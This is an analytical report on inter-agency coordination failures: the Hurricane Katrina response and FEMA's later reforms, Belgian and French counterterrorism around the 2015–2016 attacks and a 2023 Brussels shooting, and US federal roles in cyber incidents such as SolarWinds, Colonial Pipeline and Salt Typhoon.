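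Most people with cars who wanted to leave got out. The city had promised transport for everyone else in its emergency plan but did not provide it. More than a month earlier, city officials had told the state and federal governments that the city lacked drivers, but none of the three governments had found any. At noon on Sunday the city opened the Superdome, a football stadium, as a "refuge of last resort".

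All three levels of government had rehearsed for a similar disaster in a 2004 exercise called Hurricane Pam, in which planners imagined a storm that flooded three-quarters of the city and killed 60,000 people. The House committee thought Chertoff should therefore have used his emergency powers on Saturday. He did not convene the group of senior officials meant to plan ahead until about 36 hours after landfall, and he never ordered the switch to a push system. His department argued that this part of the plan applied only to disasters that came with little or no notice.

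### Twenty-one hours to confirm a flood

The storm came ashore at about 6:10 a.m. on Monday. At 8:14 the local office of the National Weather Service reported a levee breach. The DHS operations centre in Washington, which was meant to collect such reports, received several more during the day, including one from the Coast Guard. Yet at 5 p.m. the centre told Chertoff and the White House that, according to preliminary reports, the levees had held.

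According to *Lack of Situational Awareness*, Senate investigators found only one basis for that statement, which was Blanco's remark on a conference call that morning that she thought the levees had not broken but that this could change. The centre's director had also seen television pictures of people drinking beer in the streets of New Orleans and taken them as a sign that the city was safe.

The reporting schedule made matters worse. The centre issued its main reports at 5 a.m. and 5 p.m., and FEMA staff had to submit their material internally five hours before each one. If news reached them at 12:30 p.m. on Monday, it was too late for the evening report and, unless someone sent a separate alert, would not go out for more than 16 hours.

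The centre did send alerts that night. One contained an account by Marty Bahamonde, the only FEMA official in the city, who had flown over it twice and seen a quarter-mile gap in a levee. But Chertoff did not use email and nobody made sure he got the message another way, so he went to bed believing the levees were intact.

White House homeland security staff circulated a report of a breach on Monday morning, but the White House did not consider the flooding confirmed until it received the centre's next main report at about 5:30 a.m. on Tuesday. That was 21 hours after the weather office's first warning.

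FEMA's director, Michael Brown, told the Senate committee that he had informed a senior White House aide of the flooding by 6 p.m. on Monday. The committee found that he had deliberately bypassed his superior, Chertoff. This resembles stovepiping in the bypass sense, except that Brown's report was true and Chertoff had the authority to act on it.

### Buses, crowds and requests that stalled

The storm destroyed telephone lines, radio links and emergency call centres. The Louisiana National Guard kept many of its boats and high-water trucks at its New Orleans headquarters, in one of the lowest parts of the city, and could not use them after the building flooded.

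On Monday evening Brown promised Blanco 500 buses for the next day. FEMA did not ask the Transportation Department for buses until about 1:30 a.m. on Wednesday, according to the timeline in *Hurricane Katrina*. The Superdome's plumbing failed on Tuesday. General evacuation of the building began on Thursday morning and ended on Saturday. As many as 200 city buses were parked safely nearby, but city officials failed to tell each other about them.

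Nagin had opened the convention centre as a second refuge on Tuesday, but no level of government dealt with evacuating it until Friday, when 1,000 National Guard troops secured the building.

Blanco asked Bush for "everything you've got" on Monday and later for 40,000 troops, but she did not specify what kind or for which tasks. By Tuesday evening the state could request military help through four channels: the compact between states, the Pentagon's liaison officer with FEMA, the National Guard Bureau in Washington, and Lieutenant General Russel Honoré, who commanded the active-duty forces sent to the region. *Military Operations*, the Senate committee's chapter on the armed forces, reports little coordination among the four. When Honoré arrived at the Superdome with only a small staff, several officials assumed a large force was close behind him.

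Honoré did not think he needed one. He wanted helicopters for rescues and buses for the evacuation, and Guard troops were already arriving from other states. The number of Guard troops in Louisiana rose from about 6,500 on Wednesday to more than 17,000 on Saturday. The state and federal governments were arguing about troop numbers while evacuees waited for buses.

Some federal requests also stalled. By early Wednesday Brown wanted the military to take over supplying food and water, but investigators found no evidence that FEMA told the Pentagon before Thursday. The deputy defense secretary had suspended the Pentagon's slow approval process on Tuesday, and the Pentagon approved the request about a day after receiving it.

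### Who would command the troops

The dispute between Bush and Blanco concerned the National Guard, which can serve under a governor or the president. *Military Operations* distinguishes three arrangements:

| Status of Guard troops | Commander | Who pays | Can they enforce the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | Governor | State | Yes |
| Title 32 | Governor | Federal government | Yes |
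| Title 10 (federal service) | President | Federal government | Generally not, unless the president invokes a law such as the Insurrection Act |

The Posse Comitatus Act sets the last limit. The Insurrection Act, its main exception, lets the president use troops to restore order, in some circumstances without the state's consent. On August 28, the vice president's lawyer suggested that the Pentagon prepare a proclamation in case of unrest.

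On Wednesday Brown urged the White House to invoke the act and "federalize" the response. William Lokey, FEMA's coordinator in Louisiana, had used that word to Brown, but later admitted he didn't know exactly what he had meant by it. Brown had seen reports of shooting and looting, and wanted troops who were "ready, willing and able to kill". Some of the worst reports were rumours that city officials had repeated. Blanco phoned Bush that afternoon to say she wanted federal troops but not federal control. She proposed a unified command in which each kept their own forces.

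Late Friday night the White House faxed Blanco a different proposal, with a letter for her to sign. Honoré would command both forces, answering to her for the Guard and to the president for the active-duty troops. If her orders conflicted with the president's, the president's would prevail.

General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considered a single chain of command a basic military principle. The White House chief of staff told Blanco's office that the arrangement would improve coordination and speed up federal help. The Pentagon had used such "dual-hat" commanders at both party conventions in 2004, but they were Guard officers, while Honoré was a regular Army officer.

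Blanco refused at 8:56 on Saturday morning. Her main stated reason was that federal control could stop the Guard from enforcing the law. Lieutenant General Steven Blum, the head of the National Guard Bureau, had given her the same warning on Thursday and told her she did not need to give up control to get more help.

This argument was good against ordinary federal service but weaker against the Insurrection Act, which would have lifted the restriction, and against the faxed proposal, under which the Guard would still have answered to her. Her stronger objection was to the clause on conflicting orders, which would have left her in command only as long as the president agreed with her.

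It is not clear whether the dispute delayed the troops. Bush ordered 7,200 soldiers and Marines to the region ten minutes after Blanco refused, and some of them had been on high alert since Wednesday. Myers said the command structure had to come first. But the White House and Blanco's office denied that the negotiations had delayed the deployment, and Honoré had advised on Thursday that the Guard was sufficient. The Senate committee could not settle the question because the White House would not let it interview the staff involved.

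The two forces worked side by side under separate commanders. Paul McHale, the Pentagon official who had recommended the dual-hat plan, later said he was glad the government had not used it, because it would have caught one officer between a president and a governor.

### Was it the structure or the people?

Before 2003 FEMA was an independent agency whose director reported to the president. After it joined DHS, the secretary stood between the director and the president and held the main emergency powers, although disasters were only one of his many duties. Additional views published with *Hurricane Katrina* quote Brown as telling the White House that FEMA was not getting the money or staff it needed. Brown had an interest in blaming DHS, but the committee confirmed that FEMA had budget shortages and that more than 15% of its posts had been vacant for over a year.

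The Heritage Foundation's *Military Support to Civilian Authorities* disputes the structural explanation. It compares Katrina with similar disasters and concludes that the military arrived at least as fast as usual and that creating DHS did not slow the response. FEMA had also performed badly after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was still an independent agency.

The Coast Guard, also part of DHS, is the best evidence that people in the department could act quickly. Its commanders moved aircraft and boats out of the storm's path and started rescues on Monday afternoon, before Chertoff knew that the levees had failed. The service saved more than 33,000 of the roughly 60,000 people whom government agencies rescued. In testimony reproduced in VPM's *Clear and Decisive Leadership* (2006), Congress's auditors praised the Coast Guard for anticipating a major disaster but criticised the government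 for not naming anyone in advance to lead the whole response.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to FEMA. The Coast Guard has its own helicopters and trained crews, and it can rescue people without a governor's request. FEMA mostly arranges for others to act, so unclear lines of authority hamper it more.

Leadership still mattered. Brown and his deputy had little or no emergency management experience before they joined FEMA, and Chertoff chose Brown as principal federal official even though Brown had not taken the required training. His replacement, Vice Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard, had taken it. But Allen could not direct other agencies until the government also made him the federal coordinating officer for three states, so the plan needed fixing even with a capable leader.

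### Three federal reports

The House and White House reports appeared in February 2006 and the Senate report in May. The House committee focused on decisions Chertoff made late or not at all. It also thought the president needed a disaster professional to advise him directly, as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs does on military matters.

The White House report, *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* (2006), put more weight on the system. It identified flaws in four areas of national preparedness, as quoted in Relias Media's *Katrina's lessons*: unified management, command within the federal government, knowledge of the plans, and regional coordination. The Senate Democratic leader, Harry Reid, called the report "understated and often-times self-congratulatory", according to The Washington Times (2006).

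The Senate committee spread the blame most widely, across the city, the state, FEMA, DHS and the White House. It wanted to abolish FEMA and build a stronger agency inside DHS that would handle both preparedness and response. The Heritage Foundation's *The Senate's Katrina Report Draft* supported the proposal to give FEMA's director direct access to the president, but opposed combining preparedness and response in one agency.

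### The 2006 reform and FEMA since 2025

Congress kept FEMA within DHS. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of October 2006 made the FEMA administrator the president's principal adviser on emergency management and required administrators to have relevant experience. It returned most preparedness work to FEMA and restricted the DHS secretary's power to take away the agency's functions or resources. It also allowed the federal government to send urgent help without waiting for a state's request.

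Command of the Guard took longer to settle. In 2006 Congress also widened the Insurrection Act to cover natural disasters, but governors objected and Congress reversed the change in 2008. Under a 2011 law, a single "dual-hat" commander usually leads both Guard and active-duty troops when they respond to a disaster together. The governor must agree to the appointment, and the state and federal chains of command stay separate.

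President Trump suggested in January 2025 that FEMA might close, and in March he ordered that states take on more of the work. Cameron Hamilton, the agency's acting head, told Congress in May that abolishing it would not serve the public, and lost his job the next day. His successor, David Richardson, had no background in emergency management. He performed the administrator's duties without formally holding the post, so the 2006 rule requiring administrators to have such experience did not bar him.

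In June 2025 Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, began requiring her approval for spending above $100,000. CNN reported that this slowed FEMA's rescue teams after deadly floods in Texas that July, but DHS denied it. If the report was right, the 2006 act did not stop a secretary from delaying FEMA's work through ordinary budget rules.

Hersher (2026) reports in *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA* that Richardson left that November and now says the administration has given up on eliminating FEMA. But a Trump-appointed panel has proposed an overhaul that would make aid harder for survivors to get and shift more of the burden to state and local agencies, according to an analysis covered in CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access*.

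The Associated Press found that Trump was taking longer to approve disaster aid and that his denials fell disproportionately on Democratic-led states (Scripps News, *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says*, 2026). Some requests may have been weaker than others, so the pattern does not prove a political motive, but it gives governors a reason to doubt that help will come. In September, Alex Brown reported that FEMA was rebuilding but that states did not know what support to count on (*FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*, 2026).

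Richardson reports in *Last Chance* that a leaked FEMA memo now proposes to wind down routine disaster assistance within six months. He supports the aim but expects the plan to fail, because officials fear headlines about staff cuts and states have come to depend on federal money. If the plan goes ahead, states will have to decide how many buses and engineers to fund on their own and how much money to keep in reserve, without knowing which disasters the federal government will treat as routine.

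## European counterterrorism and the Paris and Brussels attacks of 2015–2016

On November 13, 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers from the Islamic State group killed 130 people in Paris. On March 22, 2016, three suicide bombers killed 32 people at Brussels airport and near the Maelbeek metro station. The same cell carried out both attacks, and Belgian authorities already knew of several of its members.

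*Commission d'enquête Attentats terroristes 22 mars 2016* (Chambre des représentants de Belgique, 2018) summarises the Belgian parliamentary inquiry into the Brussels attacks. The inquiry found that no service had refused to cooperate, but some had an insular mentality. It also found severe staff shortages, which makes Belgium a useful case for distinguishing rivalry from lack of capacity.

### Many national services and a few shared databases

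In Belgium, local police handle neighbourhood work, and five specialised units of the federal police investigate terrorism for the federal prosecutor. The country has a civilian intelligence service, State Security, and a military one. A separate body, OCAM, assesses threats using information the other services send it. Brussels alone has six local police zones, and Belgian security experts said after the attacks that little information passed between the zones, according to The Times of Israel's *Brussels attacks probe highlights intel sharing failures*. France has a domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, a foreign one, the DGSE, and two national police forces. The Paris police also have their own intelligence branch.

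Under the European Union's treaty, national security remains the "sole responsibility of each Member State". Governments want to control who learns about their sources, and national courts and parliaments oversee spying. Europol, the EU's police agency, analyses what national police forces send it but cannot arrest anyone. The security services cooperate mostly outside EU institutions, through the Counter Terrorism Group, an informal forum of about 30 services set up after the September 11 attacks. The Belgian inquiry thought a real European intelligence service would require changing the treaties.

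Belgium's State Security deals directly with 88 foreign services in 74 countries. When a foreign service allowed State Security to pass on a secret, it was not always clear whether the permission covered every Belgian agency or only one.

The shared databases had gaps of their own:

| Database | What it could show in 2015 | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Schengen Information System, used by police and border guards in most of Europe | Whether a country wanted someone arrested or discreetly checked | The full file behind the request, or a suspect whom no country had entered |
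| Europol's files on foreign fighters | Links between suspects from different countries | Suspects whom national police had not reported |
| Eurodac, a register of asylum seekers' fingerprints | Where someone had applied for asylum | Whether he had a criminal record or extremist views |
| Belgium's national police database | Police reports from around the country | Most of what the intelligence services knew |

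In March 2016 the EU's counterterrorism coordinator reported that member states had entered about 2,800 confirmed foreign fighters in Europol's main file on such fighters, although an estimated 5,000 EU citizens had gone to Syria and Iraq. Five countries had supplied more than 90% of the entries made in 2015.

### The Abdeslam brothers

Early in 2015, Belgian police stopped Brahim Abdeslam in a drugs case. He was on a terrorism watch list and carrying a booklet about parental consent for jihad, and police found a USB drive behind his car radio. They also seized electronic devices from the apartment he shared with his younger brother, Salah. Nobody analysed the drive or the devices, according to Fox News' *Report details how police failed to stop ISIS cell*, which draws on a report by Comité P, the Belgian police watchdog.

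Belgian police questioned both Abdeslam brothers and released them. Judicial authorities ordered further monitoring, but the police dropped the file, which was at first marked "urgent", because they were short of staff (VRT NWS's *Lack of means to focus further on Abdeslam brothers*). Expatica's *Belgium dropped probe into Paris attackers before massacre* dates the decision to drop it to nine months before the Paris attacks and attributes it to a shortage of money.

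The Brussels Times' *Paris attacks police missed 13 opportunities to find the perpetrators* lists other leads from the watchdog's report. In February 2015 the police obtained phone records showing that Salah, who escaped after the attacks, had been in contact with terrorism suspects, but no one had time to study the records. In March Spain asked about a trip Brahim had made, and Belgian police answered only after the attacks, in which Brahim blew himself up in a Paris café. Information about Bilal Hadfi, another of the Paris bombers, went unused for six months because no investigators were available.

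### Athens and Gaziantep

In January 2015, Abdelhamid Abaaoud, a Belgian who later helped lead the November attacks in Paris, was directing another cell from Athens. Belgian police raided the cell's hideout in Verviers on January 15, but Abaaoud got away. In its July 2016 report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (Fenech and Pietrasanta, 2016), the French parliamentary inquiry argued that the Belgians had acted too hastily and ruined the chance to arrest him. The Belgian inquiry replied that the cell had been about to attack and that Belgian and Greek police had consulted each other at length before the raid.

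The Belgian reply is persuasive about the timing, because waiting could have cost lives in Belgium. Arresting everyone at once would have been better, but the Greek police would have had to find Abaaoud first. A single European force would also have had to choose between acting immediately and waiting until he was found.

The warning from Turkey is a clearer example of a failed handoff. On June 11, 2015, Turkish police arrested Ibrahim El Bakraoui, later one of the airport bombers, in Gaziantep, near the Syrian border. He was on conditional release from a Belgian prison at the time. Turkey expelled him to the Netherlands, and he landed there before the notice of his expulsion arrived. After the Brussels attacks, Turkey's president said Belgium had ignored the warning.

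Turkey treated expulsions as a consular matter, while Belgium's police liaison officer was based in Istanbul, not at the embassy in Ankara. The inquiry found that this officer had followed the rules but criticised the federal police's central terrorism office for not being vigilant enough. That office was in an "existential crisis" after reorganisations, staff cuts and weak leadership. Belgium also had no rules for sharing information on radicalised offenders between the security services and the courts that supervised their release. Those courts often could not see the relevant intelligence because it was secret.

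Ibrahim's brother Khalid bombed the metro. Belgium had been seeking him since December 2015 on suspicion of renting a hideout for the Paris attackers.

### The roadside check

On the morning after the Paris attacks, French gendarmes stopped a car heading for Belgium near Cambrai and checked Salah Abdeslam's papers. A Belgian alert on him in the Schengen database concerned ordinary crime and asked only for a discreet check, in which officers record where a person is and who is with him but do not hold him. The gendarmes let him go before the information about his militant links arrived. Police did not catch him until March 18, 2016, four days before the Brussels attacks.

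The French inquiry criticised both the alert on Salah Abdeslam and the exchange of information. The Belgian inquiry concluded that Belgium had followed all the rules and that its international police office had been particularly vigilant in its response. Both could be right, since an official can enter an alert correctly and answer questions promptly without the officer at the roadside learning that the man he has stopped is suspected of extremism. Belgian police had suspected Abdeslam of extremism since early 2015, so the alert could have included this.

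### Shortage or rivalry?

The watchdog counted 13 missed chances to identify the Paris attackers and attributed six to staff shortages, according to NDTV and The Local, which both cite the newspaper *De Tijd*. Better relations between agencies would not have helped with the unread phone records, because the police already had them. Among the published examples, the clearest sign of withholding is that prosecutors did not pass on secret information about attacks Abaaoud was organising in Western Europe. They may have been protecting an investigation, but the press accounts do not give their reason.

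Only about 11,000 of the federal police's 13,500 posts were filled at the time of the attacks, and the Brussels counterterrorism unit kept a list of "red files" that it could not investigate. A legal rule also added to the backlog by requiring State Security to hand a case to the judicial authorities as soon as it strongly suspected a crime. The judicial authorities often closed these cases for lack of staff or evidence. State Security had to stop watching the suspects it handed over, and no one else took over the surveillance.

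The inquiry called the lack of a sharing culture the biggest problem. Local and federal police recorded information in different systems, and the services' databases were not always connected. Some services received too little information and others more than they could read. Better sharing can make this overload worse. If a unit can study 100 files a year and receives 150, it leaves a third unread. If other agencies send it 50 more, it leaves half unread unless it gets more staff, and it needs to choose well which files to read.

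The vacancies and the red files were real, but agencies also have a reason to emphasise shortages, because doing so brings them money without blaming anyone in particular. There is much less evidence that Belgian services withheld information to gain an advantage over each other. Since 2006, officials who knowingly withhold relevant information from OCAM have risked up to six months in prison under Belgian law, though the law has never defined "relevant".

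### New centres and wider access

Belgium expanded its shared database of suspected extremists and set up joint centres where police, intelligence officers and OCAM compare cases. Unlike American fusion centres, the Belgian centres are paired with bodies that also include prosecutors and decide what to do about a suspect. *L'attentat commis à Bruxelles le 16 octobre 2023* (Dillen, 2024) records the head of the federal police describing four levels of this system: a national task force, the joint centres, local task forces and prevention teams in the municipalities. A 2017 law lets the intelligence services keep tapping a suspect's phone after he leaves Belgium. France and Belgium also posted liaison officers to each other's intelligence services, which improved the exchange of information, according to the Chambre des représentants de Belgique.

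Europol opened a counterterrorism centre in January 2016 to support national investigations. EU rules adopted in 2018 generally require countries to enter an alert in the Schengen database for anyone they are seeking in a terrorism case. Both changes make it easier to share information once a country has recognised a suspect as a terrorist, which Belgium had not clearly done in its alert on Salah.

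The French inquiry proposed a national counterterrorism agency modelled on the American centre. In 2017 President Emmanuel Macron instead set up a small coordinating centre in his own office, and the DGSI later became the lead service. These changes did not prevent an employee of the Paris police intelligence branch from killing four colleagues in an attack in October 2019. Some co-workers had reported in 2015 that he had approved of a terrorist attack, but nobody made a formal complaint, so the warning stayed in one office and coordination between services could not help.

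Germany had run a joint counterterrorism centre since 2004, with about 40 federal and state agencies. In 2016 officials there repeatedly discussed Anis Amri, a Tunisian asylum seeker who used more than a dozen identities. That December he drove a lorry into a Berlin Christmas market, killing 12 people; another victim died years later. Bruno Jost, a former federal prosecutor who investigated the case for the Berlin government, found that the police had generally watched Amri only on weekdays and had stopped in June. He also thought the authorities could have kept Amri in custody in July, when police in southern Germany caught him with forged papers. The agencies had shared a lot of information about him, but the centre had no chief who could order any of them to act.

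### The Brussels shooting of October 2023

On October 16, 2023, Abdesalem Lassoued, a Tunisian living illegally in Brussels, shot dead two Swedish football supporters and seriously wounded another Swede. Police killed him the next morning. Most parts of the reformed Belgian system had dealt with him before the attack.

In July 2016 Italian police told Belgium that a man called Abdesslem Laswad was becoming radicalised and wanted to join Islamic State, and asked about three Belgian phone numbers. State Security found that the numbers belonged to anonymous prepaid cards, but did not tell the other services, because the services had agreed to reply only when a search produced a match. In 2019 State Security checked a list of asylum seekers that included "Abdessa Lassoued" and found nothing under that spelling. It connected the names only in May 2022, when the immigration office supplied the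 alias, according to *Enquête de contrôle sur la position d'information des services de renseignement*, a report by Belgium's intelligence watchdog, the Comité permanent R.

OCAM made the same connection. It told the immigration office that Lassoued was "possibly radicalised" and suggested asking the federal police, but did not describe the Italian warning, which it regarded as belonging to the service that had sent it. On June 14 the Brussels local task force discussed about 50 people, including Lassoued, who was reportedly preaching outside a mosque. Nobody mentioned the warning, although OCAM, the federal police and both intelligence services had received it. OCAM had probably not searched the full text of its files before the meeting, and it thought the federal police should have raised the warning.

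These details come from *Enquête de contrôle relative à la position d'information de l'Organe de Coordination* (2024), a joint report by the two watchdogs, the Comité permanent P and the Comité permanent R. The watchdogs concluded that the six-year-old warning and the report of preaching together would not have justified even a preliminary investigation under OCAM's criteria. State Security did investigate him but closed the case in April 2023 after finding no sign that he supported extremism. The Comité permanent R made no recommendations to either intelligence service, though it thought State Security should have reported its failed search in 2016. State Security replied that reporting every failed search would mean hundreds or thousands of extra messages a year.

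In August 2023 an asylum seeker told police that Lassoued had threatened to kill him and had a terrorism conviction in Tunisia. The terrorism claim was false, but it brought the case to the joint centre in Antwerp. A meeting on the case was due on October 17, the day after the shooting.

Belgium had a better chance of stopping Lassoued as an ordinary fugitive. He had escaped from a Tunisian prison in 2011 while serving a sentence of more than 26 years for crimes including attempted murder. In June 2022 Belgian police contacted Tunisia about him, and Tunisia issued an international alert the day the Brussels task force met. The alert was visible in Belgium's national police database, but two weeks later local police reported that he was not in it, perhaps because officers had searched for a different spelling of his name.

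Tunisia's request for Belgium to extradite Abdesalem Lassoued reached the Brussels prosecutors on September 8, 2022. Four days later an employee attached a note to ask how to classify the case and which police force should handle it. Staff put the file in a cupboard, where it remained for 13 months, according to the Conseil supérieur de la Justice's *Enquête particulière sur l'affaire « Abdesalem Lassoued »* (2024). The only magistrate who specialised in such cases had no substitute and did not know how to use the case-tracking software. Staff also skipped a check of open files due in spring 2023, and the Justice Ministry had no system for following up on requests.

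Staffing may have contributed to the failure. The prosecutors' office had filled only 82% of its magistrates' posts in 2023, and the unit's new cases had risen by 35% since 2019. But the Conseil supérieur de la Justice put more weight on poor internal control. The unit had stable administrative staff and received only 22 new extradition requests in 2023, few enough to track on a handwritten list.

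Handling the request might not have prevented the attack, because the courts might have refused to extradite him. But prosecutors could have sought his arrest while the courts considered the case, and the local police had known since at least June 2022 where he was staying.

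## Overlapping agency roles in major cyber incidents

When someone breaks into a water company's computers, the police see a crime, intelligence officers want to know whether a foreign government is responsible, engineers worry about the chlorine dose, and managers worry about repair bills and lawsuits. All of these concerns may be valid, and in the first hours usually nobody can tell which matters most, because a spy and an extortionist may use the same stolen password. The government therefore has to send people before it knows which agency should handle the case. Belgian police, by contrast, knew that a terrorism file belonged with the terrorism investigators, even if nobody had time to read it.

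### The American scheme of 2016

President Obama's solution was to send several agencies at once, each leading a different part of the work. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), known as Directive 41, divides it like this:

| Work | Lead agency | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | FBI | Collecting evidence, identifying the intruder, finding ways to disrupt him |
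| Asset response | Homeland Security, now through CISA | Helping the victim protect and repair its systems, identifying others at risk |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Combining intelligence and identifying what is missing |

Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, said the White House directive would help victims who ask "who do I call for help?", according to MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*. A victim can call either the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security, and the first agency to learn of an incident must quickly notify the other relevant agencies. But federal responders generally let the victim decide whether to tell other companies or the public.

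For incidents likely to harm national security, the economy or public safety, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. White House committees can order one, and any two agencies that regularly sit on the White House's cyber response group can request one. Despite the group's name, each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment unless it agrees otherwise. If the FBI and CISA disagree, neither can overrule the other, so they have to settle it between themselves or take it to the White House.

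### Watching an intruder or removing him

The agencies' aims conflict most directly over timing. Investigators who watch an intruder may identify him and find other victims, but the network's owner usually wants him out. Under Directive 41, responders must balance investigation and national security against a quick return to normal operations, but the directive does not rank these aims.

Waiting can help the defenders too. Suppose an intruder has built four hidden entrances, and after one day the defenders have a 60% chance of having found each one. The chance that they have found all four is only 13%, and if they close the ones they know about, they alert him while he can still get back in. If two weeks of watching raises the chance for each entrance to 95%, the chance of finding all four rises to 81%, but the intruder has two more weeks to steal files.

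In March 2014 the Department of Homeland Security warned the Office of Personnel Management, which holds records on federal employees, that hackers were in its network. Officials watched the hackers for about two months and expelled them in late May, when the hackers came close to the background-check files. A 2016 House Oversight Committee staff report found that a second intruder had entered on May 7 with a contractor's login and that the expulsion had missed him. Hackers later took background-check records on 21.5 million people. The second intruder might have succeeded anyway, since the office's defences were poor. In this case the defenders themselves chose to wait, so the choice between watching intruders and expelling them does not always divide agencies as neatly as the directive's categories suggest.

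The FBI made a similar choice in July 2021, after a criminal gang used software from the company Kaseya to lock the computers of up to 1,500 businesses. The FBI had secretly obtained a key to unlock them. *The Washington Post* reported that the FBI withheld the key for almost three weeks, partly to avoid alerting the gang to an operation it was planning against them. The gang went offline before the operation began. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told Congress that several agencies had made the decision together. The coordination therefore seems to have worked as intended, but the businesses harmed by the delay had no say in the decision.

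### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, made software called Orion that many federal agencies used to manage their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company, perhaps as early as January 2019, and hid malicious code in Orion updates. Around 18,000 customers installed them. The hackers then exploited that access at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

FireEye, a private security firm, exposed the SolarWinds operation in December 2020 after the hackers had broken into its own network. On December 13 CISA ordered civilian agencies to protect their systems, and three days later the White House activated a coordination group, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. The group consisted of CISA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, with support from the NSA.

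The government had missed an earlier clue. *Wired* reported in 2023 that the Justice Department had noticed suspicious traffic from one of its Orion servers in May 2020. The department and outside investigators asked SolarWinds about it, but the company found no flaw in its software. The department said it had told CISA at the time, while an NSA spokesperson complained that nobody had told the NSA. Involving the NSA might have helped, although the people who examined the server did not understand what they were seeing.

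Once the agencies knew about the intrusion, they still had trouble exchanging information, for reasons that need not involve protecting their turf. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) described sharing as "often slow, difficult, and time consuming." FedScoop's *Federal agencies struggled to share information in SolarWinds aftermath, GAO finds* reports that an official in the intelligence director's office blamed differences in classification between police, intelligence agencies and companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that federal contracts stopped his company from telling one agency that hackers had broken into another. Microsoft had to approach each victim separately and ask it to alert the others.

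The hackers also ran part of the operation from rented servers inside the United States, where the NSA generally may not monitor private networks. General Paul Nakasone, the NSA's director, told senators in March 2021 that "we can't see all the dots". He explained that foreign hackers could rent an American server, use it and abandon it before investigators obtained a warrant, according to CyberScoop's *US lacks visibility into digital espionage at home, NSA boss says*. Several senators invited him to request wider surveillance powers, but he declined, according to Nextgov's *Nakasone deflects senators' invitations to seek domestic spying powers* (2021). He suggested instead that companies could share more, and that the law could push internet infrastructure firms to learn more about their customers.

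The ban on domestic monitoring explains only part of the failure, because the government could monitor its own networks. SC Media's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange* reports that half of the 24 agencies auditors examined said gaps in their monitoring and logs had slowed their response, and only nine could say confidently whether there had been suspicious activity linked to the flaw. Better records would have helped without giving the NSA access to private traffic.

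Coordination improved somewhat within months. When Chinese hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers in early 2021, the White House brought private companies into the coordination group, and agencies told GAO that this made the response more efficient. The White House stood down both groups that April because the number of victims had fallen sharply, according to its *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021).

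### Colonial Pipeline

On May 7, 2021, employees of Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on a company computer. A criminal group called DarkSide had locked files on the company's business network. Colonial feared that the attack would spread, so it shut down a pipeline that carried about 45% of the East Coast's fuel. It restarted the pipeline on May 12, after drivers had emptied thousands of filling stations.

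Colonial called the FBI on the first day, and the FBI brought in CISA. CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told senators on May 11 that the company had not contacted his agency directly and that CISA was still waiting for technical details it could use to warn others. The FBI had met Directive 41's requirement by notifying CISA, but neither agency could make Colonial hand over the details quickly.

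The White House put the Energy Department in charge of the federal response because the main public danger was a fuel shortage. The Transportation Security Administration, better known for screening airline passengers, was responsible for pipeline security and had relied on voluntary guidelines. Later that month it ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, and it later extended the deadline to 24.

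Colonial benefited from calling the FBI early. The company had paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in bitcoin. Within a month the FBI traced and seized most of it, by then worth about $2.3 million because bitcoin's price had fallen.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers who broke into American telecommunications companies. The public learned of the intrusions from press reports in September and October 2024, and the FBI and CISA confirmed on October 25 that they were investigating. In November the two agencies said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. The White House had counted nine affected companies by late December. In August 2025 the FBI said the hackers had affected at least 200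 American organisations.

In January 2025, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said the agency had earlier seen some of this activity on government networks without realising that it belonged to the same campaign. She said that discovery and tips from industry helped law enforcement obtain copies of servers the hackers had leased. So officials can get around the domestic-server problem when one agency recognises the traffic and another has the legal power to obtain the server.

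Most of the victims were not notified directly. The FBI notified the people whose calls or texts the hackers had intercepted, but NBC News reported that the bureau had no plans to alert most of those whose call records had been stolen. In early December 2024, officials could not say when the companies would be rid of the hackers, and they advised the public to use encrypted messaging. CISA's representative recommended it without reservation. The FBI's representative preferred "responsibly managed" encryption, which companies can unlock under a court order. Federal law already required telephone companies to build in a way for investigators to carry out wiretaps, and the systems used for this had become a security problem because the hackers targeted them.

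Neither the FBI nor CISA could order the telephone companies to improve their security. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates them, ruled in January 2025 that the wiretap law already required them to secure their networks. In November 2025, under new leadership, the commission withdrew the ruling, calling it unlawful and ineffective, and pointed to improvements the companies had made voluntarily.

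The Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts that had investigated major incidents since 2022, might have explained all this. In 2024 it blamed avoidable mistakes at Microsoft for letting Chinese hackers read American officials' email. It was examining Salt Typhoon when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's, in January 2025. The board could not compel testimony, and some members worked for companies in the same industry as those it investigated. But the agencies and telephone companies have less reason than the board did to publish an account of their mistakes.

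### Who must report, and to whom

Federal regulators have written reporting rules for the industries they oversee, each for its own purpose. A 2023 Homeland Security report counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force, run by 22 agencies. The main deadlines that regulators and Congress have set since 2021 differ considerably:

| Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline operators | CISA | 24 hours (at first 12) | Transportation Security Administration, 2021 |
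| Banks | Their federal regulator | 36 hours | Banking regulators, 2021 |
| Publicly traded companies | Investors | Four business days after finding the incident material | Securities and Exchange Commission, 2023 |
| Critical infrastructure companies | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | 2022 act, rule still pending |

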